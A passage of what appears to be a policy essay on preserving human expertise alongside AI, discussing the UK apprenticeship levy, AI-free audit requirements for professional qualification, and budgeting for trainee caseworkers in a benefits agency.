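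Britain's experience with shared funding is discouraging. In 2017, the government began charging large employers, including public bodies, a levy of 0.5% of their pay bill, which they could recover by training apprentices. In the levy's first full academic year, the number of new apprentices in England fell by about a quarter. Many employers spent the money on existing staff, including some managers. Other rules changed at the same time, so the levy may not explain the whole fall. Even so, it shows that a training fund may not reach novices unless its rules define who counts as one.

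Professional standards could preserve human competence more directly. An institute of public auditors might refuse to qualify anyone who hadn't carried out a certain number of audits without AI. Every employer of qualified auditors would then need trainees to get that practice, and none could undercut the others by skipping it. Lovett suggests a voluntary credential instead, for people who have shown that they know the work themselves. The main objection is that associations can also use such rules to exclude newcomers and keep fees high. Benefits caseworkers often have no professional body, so a civil service academy would have to set their standard.

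Neither of these would help a benefits agency much with its 28 posts, since it has few rivals to share the cost with. The agency needs money that survives the next round of cuts, and the best time to secure it is before introducing the AI. If the agency writes in its business case that the system will save 200 posts and that 28 more must stay for practice and training, the finance ministry decides on both together. If it asks for the 28 posts three years later, they will look like a new expense. A legal minimum would be harder to cut, like the budget line for American weapons designers, but also harder to adjust when AI improves.

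The agency could strengthen its case by stating in advance what would justify shrinking the programme. For example, it might test both its caseworkers and a second AI system on the planted errors. If the caseworkers caught nothing that the second system missed for several years in a row, the agency could reduce the reserved claims from 5% to 2% and keep 16 trainees instead of 40.
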